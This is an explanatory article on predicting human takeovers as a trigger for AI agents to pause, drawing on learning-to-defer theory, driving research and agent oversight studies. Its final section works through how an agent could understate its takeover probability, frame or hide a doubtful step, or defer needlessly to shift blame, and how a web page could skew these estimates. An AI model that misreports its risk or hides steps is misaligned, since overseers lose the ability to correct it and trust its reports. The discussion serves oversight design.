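# Predicting human takeover as a runtime trigger for AI deferral

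## What it means to defer when a takeover is predicted

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that works through a task one action at a time, such as running a command, editing a file or filling in a form on a website. Its users can stop it, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), approving each action becomes impossible as tasks grow longer. Agents therefore need defined points at which they pause for human input, and these should depend on how risky an action is and whether anyone can reverse it. One proposal for finding these points while the agent is running is to have it estimate, before each action, how likely the responsible person is to intervene, and pause when the likelihood is high.

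Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in a code repository; some sit on the user's machine and others on a server that a team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic wants its software to block such a command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

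The user here is the overseer, the person who watches the agent or can be called on, and who can stop, correct or replace its action. If the user spots the delete command and cancels it, that is a takeover. The takeover is needed if cancelling the command prevents real damage, and it would still be needed if the user were away and could not step in. Deferral happens earlier, when the agent pauses before running the command and hands the decision to the user. To defer based on a forecast, the agent needs a takeover predictor, which is a model that estimates the probability that the overseer would step in at the current step, and a gate, which is the rule that uses this probability to choose between acting and deferring.

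Some interruptions are not deferrals. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that can let a proposed action run, withhold it and send the agent feedback so that it proposes something else, or suspend the work and ask a human for missing information, authorisation or preferences. Only the last option hands over a decision. Claude Code's auto mode relies mostly on feedback. It returns a blocked action to the agent with a reason, and calls the human only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. In the branch example, the agent might then delete only the local branches, and the user, who may have wanted the ones on the server deleted too, would never learn that there was a question.

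A takeover does not have to end the agent's work. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, treats an intervention as a temporary exception. For example, a driver halts an automatic parking manoeuvre until a group of preschoolers has passed, and then the car carries on. By contrast, an emergency stop shuts the system down, and a reconfiguration changes it permanently. Herrmann adds that a user who keeps making the same intervention has a reason to reconfigure the system. Likewise, if an agent defers at every cleanup to ask whether to include remote branches, someone should write the answer into its instructions.

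### Three quantities a gate could use

A deferral trigger could be based on the probability that the overseer will step in, that the agent is wrong, or that the overseer would do better. In the simplest cases, these probabilities rise and fall together, so it is easy to treat them as one number.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan et al., 2026) bases deferral on the chance that the user will take over. Its predictor estimates p(yₜ = 1 | oₜ, âₜ, τₜ₋₁), which has no term for whether the agent is right. Here yₜ is 1 if the user steps in at step t, oₜ is what the web page shows, âₜ is the action the agent proposes, and τₜ₋₁ is the history of the task so far.

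People sometimes take over when the system has made no error, because they would prefer a different approach. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024), 17 drivers recorded a reason each time they overrode their car's speed control. Most often, they wanted a different driving style in situations the system was built to handle. An overseer who is absent, tired or too trusting can also let an error pass without taking over. Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic warns that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. In other cases the agent is wrong but nobody could do better, because the task can no longer be saved or the overseer knows less than the agent does.

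A takeover can even do harm. *ReplayRCA* (2026) places an AI supervisor over an agent in a simulated back office and lets the supervisor replace one irreversible action per run. The supervisor is told that intervening when the agent would have succeeded can break the agent's work, and that this counts against the supervisor just as missing a mistake does.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how far an agent's risk of failure diverges from the benefit of a handover. They replayed agents to a given point in a task, and from there tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, handing over was the best choice at 46% of the points where the estimated risk of failure was above 0.7. At 48% it was better to quit, because a handover was no longer worthwhile. Rescaling the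 risk scores does not separate the hopeless cases from those an expert could rescue, because it leaves the points in the same order.

In a live test on 300 new tasks, a gate trained on the results of handovers led to fewer handovers than a gate triggered by the risk of failure (35% of tasks against 48%) and more completed tasks (45% against 37%). The helper in that test was a stronger model, GPT-5.4, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for human overseers, although the reason for the gap applies to people too.

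The main reason to build a gate on the chance of a takeover is that it is easier to learn than whether the agent is wrong or whether the overseer would do better. Every session records when the person stepped in. Finding out whether the agent was wrong requires a judge, and finding out whether the overseer would have done better requires a second run of the same situation. Zhang and colleagues could arrange that second run only because their tasks could restart from any point. Ordinary work can't be restarted this way, for example after branches on a shared server have been deleted.

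### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose that a pause costs c, whatever the overseer then decides, and that acting at a step where the overseer would have stepped in costs L. Let p be the probability of a takeover at this step. If the agent defers, the cost is c for certain. If it acts, it loses L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is p × L. Deferring is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than c, that is, when

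p > c/L.

Suppose a pause takes 2 minutes of the user's time, and continuing when the user would have taken over causes a problem that takes 30 minutes to fix. The agent should then pause whenever the probability of a takeover exceeds 2/30, or about 6.7%. Even an agent that is 90% sure the user would let it continue should ask, because a 10% chance of losing 30 minutes is an expected loss of 3 minutes, while asking takes only 2.

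The threshold, c/L, depends on the action. If restoring the deleted branches would take a working day of 480 minutes, the agent should ask whenever the probability is above 0.4%. If a wrong file search would waste only one minute, c/L is 2, which no probability can reach, so the agent should never ask. The rule therefore takes reversibility into account, as the Singapore document recommends for pauses.

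The derivation assumes that a pause averts the whole loss and takes the same amount of the overseer's time each time. Some designers count that time only when the pause turns out to be needless, because the overseer would have spent it anyway. The threshold then becomes c/(c + L), or 6.25% with the same figures. Formal deferral rules also account for mistakes by the overseer. A harder problem is that L is defined here as the loss from ignoring a takeover that the overseer would have made. If a user approves everything, p is close to zero, and a gate that applies the rule correctly lets the delete command through. To protect the branches, a gate has to use the probability that a takeover is needed, with the damage as L.

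### What a bad probability costs

The rule also depends on p being accurate, especially near the threshold. Suppose the predictor gives a 5% chance of takeover for a certain kind of step. The estimated loss from acting is 1.5 minutes, less than the 2 minutes for a pause, so the agent acts. If overseers in fact step in at 15% of such steps, the true expected loss is 4.5 minutes, and the agent makes the wrong choice at every step of that kind. Predicting 30% instead of 40% is an error of the same size, but it would change nothing because the agent defers either way.

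A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that a takeover happens at about 20% of the steps given a 20% probability. Calibration is necessary here but not sufficient, because a predictor that gives every step the base rate (the share of all steps at which a takeover happens) is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one step from another. People who test predictors therefore also count hits and errors. Precision is the share of deferrals at which a takeover was due, and recall is the share of due takeovers at which the agent deferred. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are. A miss is a step at which the agent acts although a takeover was due. A needless deferral is a pause where the overseer would have let the agent continue. Coverage is the share of steps that the agent handles without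 deferring.

The table uses an invented case of 1,000 steps with a takeover base rate of 15%, so 150 takeovers are expected. A pause takes up 2 minutes, and a missed takeover takes up 30.

| Gate | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never defers | 85% | none | 0% | 0 | 4,500 min |
| Always defers | 15% | 15% | 100% | 0.26 | 2,000 min |
| Defers at 200 steps, 90 of them due | 83% | 45% | 60% | 0.51 | 2,200 min |

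The gate that never asks has the highest accuracy, meaning the share of steps it classifies correctly, but also the highest loss. Never asking can also score high accuracy on real data. In Guo and colleagues' test set, where takeovers make up about one step in seven, never asking scores 85.3% accuracy with an F1 of zero, while always asking scores 14.7% with an F1 of 0.257.

The selective gate has the best F1, but its total cost is higher than that of asking at every step. It acts without asking at 800 steps, 80% of the total, and misses 60 takeovers there. That miss rate of 7.5% is above the 6.7% threshold, so on average it should have asked at those steps too. F1 doesn't capture this because it weighs a miss and a needless deferral equally. When the base rate is already above c/L, asking is the default, and a predictor helps only if it finds steps where the risk is low enough to act without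 asking.

Turan (2026) found something similar in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 hand-labelled actions of coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan set a penalty of 1 for stopping a safe action, 5 for letting through one that needed approval and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked. Sending almost everything to the human gave the lowest penalty. Turan points out that the 50-to-1 ratio was a choice. A lower ratio would have left more decisions to the agent. Also, c does not stay fixed if people tire, because the hundredth pause of a day may get a worse answer than the first.

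### Takeovers on the road

Much of the evidence on when people overrule a machine, and a vocabulary for describing it, come from research on driving automation. The usual scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the role that the driver and system are expected to play, regardless of how well they play it, so a driver who neglects to watch the road is still expected to watch it.

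At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and controls the speed while a person must watch it. *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor." Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers such systems, the driver stays responsible throughout and can override the assistance at any time with the brake, accelerator, steering or transmission. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system drives and the person may do other things, but must be available when the system issues a takeover request. SAE International's *Automated Driving* defines this request as a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving.

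A takeover request is a kind of deferral, but it differs from the coding agent's in two ways. A car usually sends one because it detects that it is leaving the conditions it was built for, not because it predicts that the driver will take over. A car at speed also cannot stop and wait for an answer, whereas software often can.

In a driver-initiated takeover, the driver takes control without a request from the system. Schwager and colleagues note that these are much more common than system-requested takeovers at lower levels of automation. They are also harder to time. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, point out that a driver may press a pedal while the assistance is still active, so the first human action and the system's switch-off are separate events. Anyone training a takeover predictor on such records has to decide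 which event counts as the takeover. A predictor trained to predict the switch-off can give its warning after the driver has begun to act.

### Where the evidence comes from

No single field studies the whole mechanism. Statistics and machine learning study when a model should leave a decision to someone else, and game theory analyzes motives. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), for example, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. Only the human knows what she wants, and only the AI knows how good its proposals are. Such models can show when an agent would gain by slanting its reports, but not how often real overseers step in.

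Evidence about when people take over has to come from observation. Human-factors researchers record drivers in simulators, where the researchers can control the moment of a takeover request, and on public roads, where there is often no request. Researchers in human–computer interaction log sessions of people working with web and coding agents and mark the steps where the person intervened. The companies that run agents have by far the most sessions and choose when to publish figures from them. Most of these records show what overseers did, but not whether they were right to do it, which is measured separately and much less often.

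## The theory of abstaining and deferring

The rule that an agent should pause when p is greater than c/L goes back to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970, according to Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*. Chow asked when a classifier, a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, should decline to answer. Later work on selective prediction studied the same question but ignored what happens to the declined cases. In learning to defer, the program passes those cases to a particular expert, whose mistakes also count.

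### Abstaining when unsure

Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing, and abstaining costs λ, a number below one half. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, state Chow's rule as follows: abstain on input x when

max_y P(y | x) < 1 − λ.

The left side is the probability of the most likely label. A classifier that answers with this label is wrong with probability 1 − max_y P(y | x). This is also its expected loss, so it should abstain when λ is lower. If the loss from abstaining is a fifth of the loss from an error, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. This is the c/L rule with L set to 1 and c to λ, except that p is now the probability of an error instead of a takeover.

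Chow's rule requires someone to put a price on abstaining. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, doubt that people can do this in many applications, and give the example of an autopilot that disengages. They let the user choose an acceptable error rate instead. Their system is a pair of functions: f, which gives a label, and g, which is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. In this notation, coverage is E[g(x)], and selective risk is the error rate among the cases that the system answers:

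R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)],

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A stricter confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the risk too. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, which shows how much error a designer can avoid by giving up a certain amount of automation.

The curve depends on how well the confidence score ranks the cases. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv had a network answer 60% of cases. 10% of the answers were wrong when they selected the cases by the network's highest output probability, and more than 20% were wrong when they selected them by how much the output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network. Only the order of the scores matters here, so scores that are far too high can still work if they rank the cases correctly. A gate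 whose threshold changes with the stakes of each action also needs accurate probabilities, because it compares them with c/L.

Geifman and El-Yaniv also give a way to choose the threshold with a guarantee. Their algorithm sorts a set of labelled cases by confidence, tries a threshold, and counts the errors k among the n cases that pass it. It then finds the error rate b for which

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^{n−j} = δ′,

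where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. If the true error rate were above b, a count as low as k would have a probability below δ′. When b is under the user's target, the algorithm tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. Each attempt is another chance to be misled by luck, so the algorithm divides the total allowance δ by the number of attempts to get δ′. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate then stays within the bound.

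They tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a network that was right 93.5% of the time. For a target error rate of 1%, the system classified 78.6% of new test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it classified 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and the later ones are independent draws from the same distribution. This is plausible for a shuffled set of photographs but less so for an agent, because each correction by the overseer changes what the agent does next and can lead to situations that never came up in the sessions used to set the threshold.

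A related technique, conformal prediction, returns a set of answers instead of a single one. Lin and colleagues describe KnowNo, a 2023 system in which a robot uses such sets to decide when to ask for help. The designer first collects tasks with known right actions and has a language model score the candidate actions in each. With 99 such tasks, the designer might set a cut-off that the right action's score reaches in 90 of them. In a new task, the robot keeps every candidate whose score reaches the cut-off. If only one remains, it carries out that action; otherwise, if there are several, it asks for help. A robot told to fetch "the mug" from a table with two mugs would probably keep both mugs as candidates and ask which one.

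If the new task is comparable to the earlier ones, the set contains the right action at least 90% of the time, even if the scores are poor. Poor scores make the sets larger, so the robot asks more often. The method needs a score for each possible action, and *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) points out that this takes a lot of computation when there are many actions. A coding agent that can type any command has no complete list of actions to score.

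The guarantee also weakens over a long task. Lin and colleagues note that if each decision has an error allowance of α, the general bound for T decisions is only Tα, so ten steps with a 5% allowance each can add up to 50%. Even the allowance for a single step assumes the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference, which fails when each step depends on the ones before it.

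### Deferring to an expert who can also be wrong

Chow's rule gives every abstention the same cost. If a human then takes the case, the cost depends on how likely the human is to get it right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore train a system on triples (x, y, m), in which x is the input, y the right label and m the expert's answer. The expert may have information that the system lacks, as a doctor does after talking to a patient. The system consists of a classifier h, which gives a label, and a rejector r, which is 0 if the system keeps the case and 1 if it defers. Its loss is

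L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The loss counts the cases in which whoever made the decision was wrong. To minimise it, the classifier should choose the most likely label, and the rejector should defer when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max_y P(y | x),

that is, when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. If each question also costs c, the expert's chance must be higher by at least c. Setting the cost of deferral to a constant, regardless of what the expert answers, gives Chow's rule again.

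Taking the overseer's accuracy into account can reverse what Chow's rule recommends. For example, an agent that is only 60% sure should keep the decision if its overseer would be right 55% of the time, while an agent that is 95% sure should hand it over if the overseer would be right 99% of the time and asking carries almost no penalty.

One simple way to apply the rule is to train a classifier, separately estimate how often the expert is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the classifier has limited capacity. In their example, the data fall into two groups and the classifier can only separate labels with a straight line. A line works well in the smaller group but not in the larger one, where the expert is always right. A classifier trained alone has to fit both groups and fits neither. If the classifier and rejector are trained together, the classifier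 can fit just the smaller group, and the rejector can send the larger one to the expert.

Learning the classifier and rejector together is hard, however. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved that when some linear classifier and rejector together make no errors, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists think is false. They could still find the best pair for moderately sized problems by exact search. For larger ones, they designed a training loss that recovers an error-free pair when one exists. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) develops losses with similar guarantees for systems that choose among several experts.

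### When the estimated probability exceeds one

The loss above counts errors, so a small change in the network's parameters usually leaves it unchanged, and the training algorithm has no direction to follow. Researchers replace it with a smooth function called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, leads to the same decisions as minimising the original loss.

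Mozannar and Sontag built a consistent surrogate by treating deferral as an extra label. For K labels, the network computes K + 1 scores, and a softmax function turns these into positive shares that add up to 1. Let s_y be the share of the right label and q the share of deferral. The loss for one case is

−log s_y − 1{m = y} · log q.

The first term rewards a high share for the right label. The second rewards a high share for deferral only when the expert was right. After training, the system defers if deferral has the largest share.

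It is tempting to read q as the probability that the expert is right, but it is something else. Call that probability p. Averaged over many similar cases, the label terms have a total weight of 1 and the deferral term has a weight of p. The best shares are proportional to the weights, so q = p/(1 + p), and solving for p gives

p = q/(1 − q).

The value of q should be 1/3 for an expert who is right half the time and 1/2 for a perfect expert. But q is a softmax share, so it can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and nothing in training keeps it from exceeding 1/2. If the network outputs q = 0.6, the estimate of the expert's accuracy is q/(1 − q) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which is not a valid probability.

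Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained such a system on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five of the classes and 20% on the other five. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Even with these values capped at 1, the estimates were off by 7.58 percentage points on average. Reading q directly as the probability was worse, with errors above 30 points.

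None of this contradicts the consistency proof. The system may still defer in the right cases, because it only compares shares to decide when to defer. Problems arise when someone uses the number itself, for example to subtract a penalty for asking a question or to tell the overseer how much the system relies on them.

To repair this, Verma and Nalisnick replaced the softmax with separate yes-or-no predictions, an approach called one-vs-all. Each label gets its own prediction, and so does the question of whether the expert is right. If g is the score for deferral, the estimate is

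p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. A score of 1.1, for instance, gives 75%. This loss is also consistent. In the same test the average error fell to 3.01 points, and across several tasks the accuracy was similar to that of the softmax version or better. The drawback is that the label probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the system can report how sure it is of its top label but not a full distribution over all of them.

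With several experts, errors in the softmax version also spread from one expert's estimate to another's. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) shows that each expert's estimate is that expert's share divided by 1 minus the sum of all experts' shares. If two experts each have a share of 0.3, each estimate is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If the second expert's share rises to 0.5 by mistake, the first expert's estimate becomes 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, although nothing about the first expert has changed. The one-vs-all version keeps the estimates separate.

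A takeover predictor that makes a single yes-or-no prediction, like the one Guo and colleagues trained for web agents, avoids the softmax problem. The problem can return if a designer adds "ask the user" to an agent's list of possible actions and treats the probability of that choice as the probability of a takeover, because that probability also depends on how highly the agent scores the other actions.

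### Three gates that disagree

Suppose an error carries a loss of 1 and a question a loss of 0.1. A risk gate applies Chow's rule with λ = 0.2, the sum of 0.1 for the question and 0.1 for the expected loss from an average overseer's errors. It defers when the agent's chance of being wrong exceeds 20%. A comparison gate defers when the overseer's chance of being right is more than 10 percentage points above the agent's. A takeover gate defers when the overseer's chance of stepping in unasked exceeds 10%. In each of these invented cases, only one gate defers.

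| Case | Agent right | Overseer right if asked | Takeover likely | Gate that defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing an obscure compiler fault | 40% | 35% | 5% | Risk |
| Deleting branches on a shared server | 85% | 99% | 3% | Comparison |
| Choosing between two equally good code libraries | 97% | 97% | 60% | Takeover |

The agent is probably wrong about the compiler fault, but its overseer is slightly more likely to be wrong. Acting has an expected loss of 0.60, while asking has an expected loss of 0.75, made up of 0.65 for the overseer's errors and 0.10 for the question. The risk gate wastes the overseer's time here because it is set for a typical overseer, who is right 90% of the time.

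With the branches, the expected loss is 0.15 for acting and 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11 for asking, so the agent should ask. The takeover gate lets the command through because this overseer rarely interrupts. The case for asking, though, assumes that the 99% describes how the overseer answers real questions. If the overseer approves requests without reading them, asking is no better than acting.

The choice of library is harder to judge. If "right" means that the code works, asking has a loss of 0.13 and acting only 0.03. But if the user has a strong preference, the agent's choice may be wrong for this user even though the code runs, and the 97% is then the wrong figure for the comparison. Someone must first decide how far the overseer's wishes count as part of the right answer, because an agent has no label to settle this, as a classifier does.

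### Deferral over a long task

Most of this theory covers a single decision with a known right answer and an expert who always responds. It also assumes that the probabilities are honest estimates, though an agent may have an incentive to distort them. In practice, often none of these conditions hold for agents.

Right answers are scarce for the intermediate steps of a task. Piatrashyn and colleagues wanted to identify mistaken steps in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but the simulation doesn't provide right answers for individual steps. They had another language model, GPT-5.2, judge 2,411 steps, and it labelled 856 incorrect. A threshold tuned on such labels will reflect the judge's mistakes. An expert's accuracy can also shift over time, for example when they get tired, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses such shifts.

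The success probabilities of individual steps are not generally enough to calculate the success probability of the whole task. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step task whose success depends on one coin toss. If both steps succeed only on heads, an estimate of 50% for each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two estimates gives 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the product is still 25%, but the task always fails.

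In their measurements on ALFWorld, success at one step was positively correlated with success at others, so multiplying the steps' true success rates underestimated the success rate of the whole run. Overconfident estimates of the steps' success rates raise the product. In their experiments, agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

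A long task also raises the question of when to hand over. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as an optimal-stopping problem for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one. At each step t out of T, the small model has an estimate B of its chance of producing a correct answer. Each further step costs κ, handing over costs γ, a wrong final answer costs L, and the larger model is right with probability q. Handing over now has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q)L. Finishing alone costs (T − t)κ + (1 − B)L. The small model should therefore hand over when

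B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

With q = 0.9, γ = 2, L = 10 and κ = 0.05, the small model should hand over at the last step if its chance of success is below 70%. When 20 steps remain, the threshold rises to 80%, because handing over early also saves those steps.

This formula leaves out the option to wait one more step before deciding. Waiting does not change the estimate on average, but it can show whether the work is going well. Shaikh proves that the best policy still compares the estimate with a threshold, but one that changes over time. That threshold is never above the simple one, because the chance to hand over later lowers the expected loss from continuing now. Shaikh also shows that the extra loss from using an imperfect estimate depends on how badly calibrated it is, and concludes that better calibration helps more than a more sophisticated decision rule. A first test with two coding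 models of different sizes confirmed two of three predictions, but it used a constant threshold, so the changing one remains untested outside simulation.

Shaikh assumes that the larger model is as likely to succeed after a late handover as after an early one. That is reasonable when the small model has only been writing text. But an agent that acts on the world can destroy the options of whoever takes over, and Lin and colleagues point out that a handover is most valuable before an irreversible step. In Shaikh's model, delaying by a step wastes a little computing time. If that step deletes the shared branches, the delay can destroy a day's work. An agent that follows a schedule of falling thresholds would therefore need to interrupt the schedule before such a command.

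Piatrashyn and colleagues tested a system that decides at each step whether to defer. A small model proposes an action, and a large model replaces that action if the small model's uncertainty is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that the large model would be called a chosen number of times per task. Handing over about 15% of decisions was enough to match the large model working alone. On ALFWorld, the small model, Qwen3-80B, completed 68% of tasks alone, and the large model, GPT-5.2, completed 78%. The combination completed 81% when it measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is higher when the small model assigns a lower probability to its own output.

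Deferring at random steps, with the same planned number of calls, reached 77%. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting help, and choosing when to get it added about four points. The researchers had calibrated the threshold on runs in which the small model worked alone. Once the large model began to step in, the small model faced different situations and its uncertainty scores shifted, so the number of calls differed slightly from the planned number. A larger shift would matter more for a gate meant to guarantee a certain error rate.

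Designers must also decide what the human does after a handover. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) distinguishes between an expert who supplies individual pieces of an output and one who takes over once. Supplying pieces can take less expert work, because an early correction prevents later errors, but it requires an expert who can keep answering piece by piece, which a larger model can do all day and a person cannot.

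### One overseer for several agents

The simplest way to protect an overseer's time is to cap the share of cases that the system may defer. Mozannar and colleagues do this with the condition P(r(x) = 1) ≤ β, where β is the cap. With β = 5%, an agent can defer 50 times in 1,000 steps and should do so where the overseer improves the outcome most. In effect, the cap raises the deferral penalty c until the number of deferrals is within the limit. The cap limits only the average, so all 50 deferrals could arrive within the same hour. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats deferral to congested experts as a problem that a system must learn to handle while it runs.

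*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time that a purchasing manager would accept. In each period, it can search old records or work on parts of the task that do not need the answer. It can also send the person a question, which stays open while the agent carries on. The person is available with probability a in each period and answers one question at a time. If a search finds the answer first, the agent withdraws its question.

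For an agent with no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds, both of which count failed searches. The first determines when to ask. The second determines when to stop searching while the question is open. After k failures, another search is worthwhile if

q(k) · (η + w/a) > c.

Here q(k) is the chance that the next search succeeds, η is the cost of the person's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, and c is the cost of a search. Wang and colleagues work through a case in which w and η are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1. The records have a 60% chance of containing the answer, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success, and success would save a cost of 3, so its expected benefit is 0.9. After five failures, the chance that the next search succeeds has dropped to about 2%, and the agent should stop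 searching.

The agent should ask sooner when the penalty for interrupting the person is lower. If the penalty is at most 1.5, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. At a penalty of 3 it should ask after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six.

An agent should sometimes ask sooner when it has other work to do, because it can continue working while it waits for an answer. An agent with nothing else to do loses that time, so it may as well search first. In one of the paper's examples, adding one unit of independent work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Allowing agents to withdraw questions can have a similar effect. In another example, it lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but again raises that probability from 50% to 75%. A low number of questions therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy is good.

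Wang and colleagues also prove that no priority score computed for each task separately can always rank the right question first. In their example, task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably is not. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches, because that agent will probably find the answer itself and leave the person free for C.

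This undermines a gate that compares each agent's probability with a fixed c/L. When agents share an overseer, c includes the delay that a question causes for the others, and this delay changes as other questions arrive. Suppose the person is available half the time and two finished tasks are waiting only for an answer, with delay costs of 4 and 1 per period. The less urgent task goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds 2 to the total delay cost. Wang and colleagues built a policy that adds up such costs for every pair of tasks. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules.

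The model assumes that the person's answers are correct, that the system knows or can estimate all the probabilities, and that each agent knows what it is missing. It can schedule questions an agent already has, but it has no way to detect that an agent should be asking one. It therefore would not have flagged the agent that was about to delete shared branches, which had no open question to send.

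### Taking control for longer than one step

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies a supervisor who can run a project personally, with AI assistance, or leave it to an autonomous agent. The model is based on the idea that errors cluster. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the result of that edit can mislead it again. The error rate in the model is a baseline plus a contribution from each earlier error, and these contributions fade over time.

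They checked the idea on 163 recorded sessions of coding agents, fitting the model to some and testing it on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. Taking earlier errors into account improved the predictions both there and in a second dataset of 9,017 decisions, of which 270 were failures. The researchers call both analyses exploratory, and their error labels are provisional. If the pattern holds, a gate that estimates the risk of each step without considering recent errors will underestimate it just after an error.

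At each moment, the policy in this model sets a rate ν at which control changes hands, rather than a fixed threshold for the supervisor to follow. The average wait is 1/ν. At a rate of two per hour, a takeover comes after half an hour on average, and the chance that it comes within ten minutes is about 28%. The policy raises the takeover rate after a run of errors and raises the rate of handing back after a quiet period. Yan and colleagues state that this describes how a supervisor's time is allocated, and that an emergency stop would need a separate mechanism.

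They trained such a policy in a simulation. It scored better than either permanent autonomy or permanent human control, but how much it used the human depended heavily on the assumptions. When the project began under the agent, the human was in control 0.9% of the time if errors triggered further errors at half the standard strength, 46.4% at the standard strength, and 73.6% at 1.5 times the standard strength. Raising the fixed penalty for human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value cut the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. A higher penalty for each change of control made the policy stay with whoever had started, so the human's share fell in projects that began under the agent and rose in those that began under the human.

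The simulation assumes that human checking weakens the chain of errors, so it cannot show how much checking would help in practice. The model also assumes that the supervisor sees every error as soon as it occurs. Yan and colleagues note that with slower detection, errors can pile up before anyone reacts, which may make it worthwhile to keep a human in control for longer even when nothing seems wrong.

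## Incentives to distort the prediction

Whoever supplies the takeover probability that a gate relies on may have a reason to distort it. A company may want to sell an agent that rarely interrupts, and a training process may reward the agent for finishing tasks without corrections. If low estimates lead to higher rewards, training will make them more common, even if nobody intends to deceive.

The coding agent that is about to delete shared branches might report a 2% chance of takeover when the true chance is 40%, so that the gate lets the command through. It might describe the command in a way that makes the user less likely to object, which lowers the true chance of takeover but not the damage. It might also defer on every trivial step so that the user gets the blame for whatever goes wrong. An outsider who controls something the agent reads, such as a web page, might lower the estimate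 for one harmful command, or raise it for hundreds of harmless ones until the user stops reading the questions.

Checking calibration can expose the false 2% prediction, because users who see such commands step in far more often than predicted, but it can't expose the reassuring presentation, because the user then lets the command through as predicted.

### When hiding a doubtful step pays

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task and loses 3 for each takeover. An overseer who clearly sees one doubtful step will correct it in 40% of cases: in 30% because it would do harm, and in 10% because she prefers another approach. The agent can still finish the task after a correction.

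If the agent leaves the step in plain view, its expected payoff is 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 8.8. If it hides the step and nobody intervenes, it gets 10. Hiding gains it 1.2 however much damage the step may do, because the payoff doesn't include damage. The agent could also switch to a safer method that nobody would object to, but if this lowers the chance of finishing from 100% to 85%, the expected payoff is 8.5, the lowest of the three. A penalty for hidden steps could make hiding worse than leaving the step in view, but if reviewers find only one in ten hidden steps, the penalty has to be above 12.

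The designer could instead charge the agent for harm, whether or not anyone stepped in.

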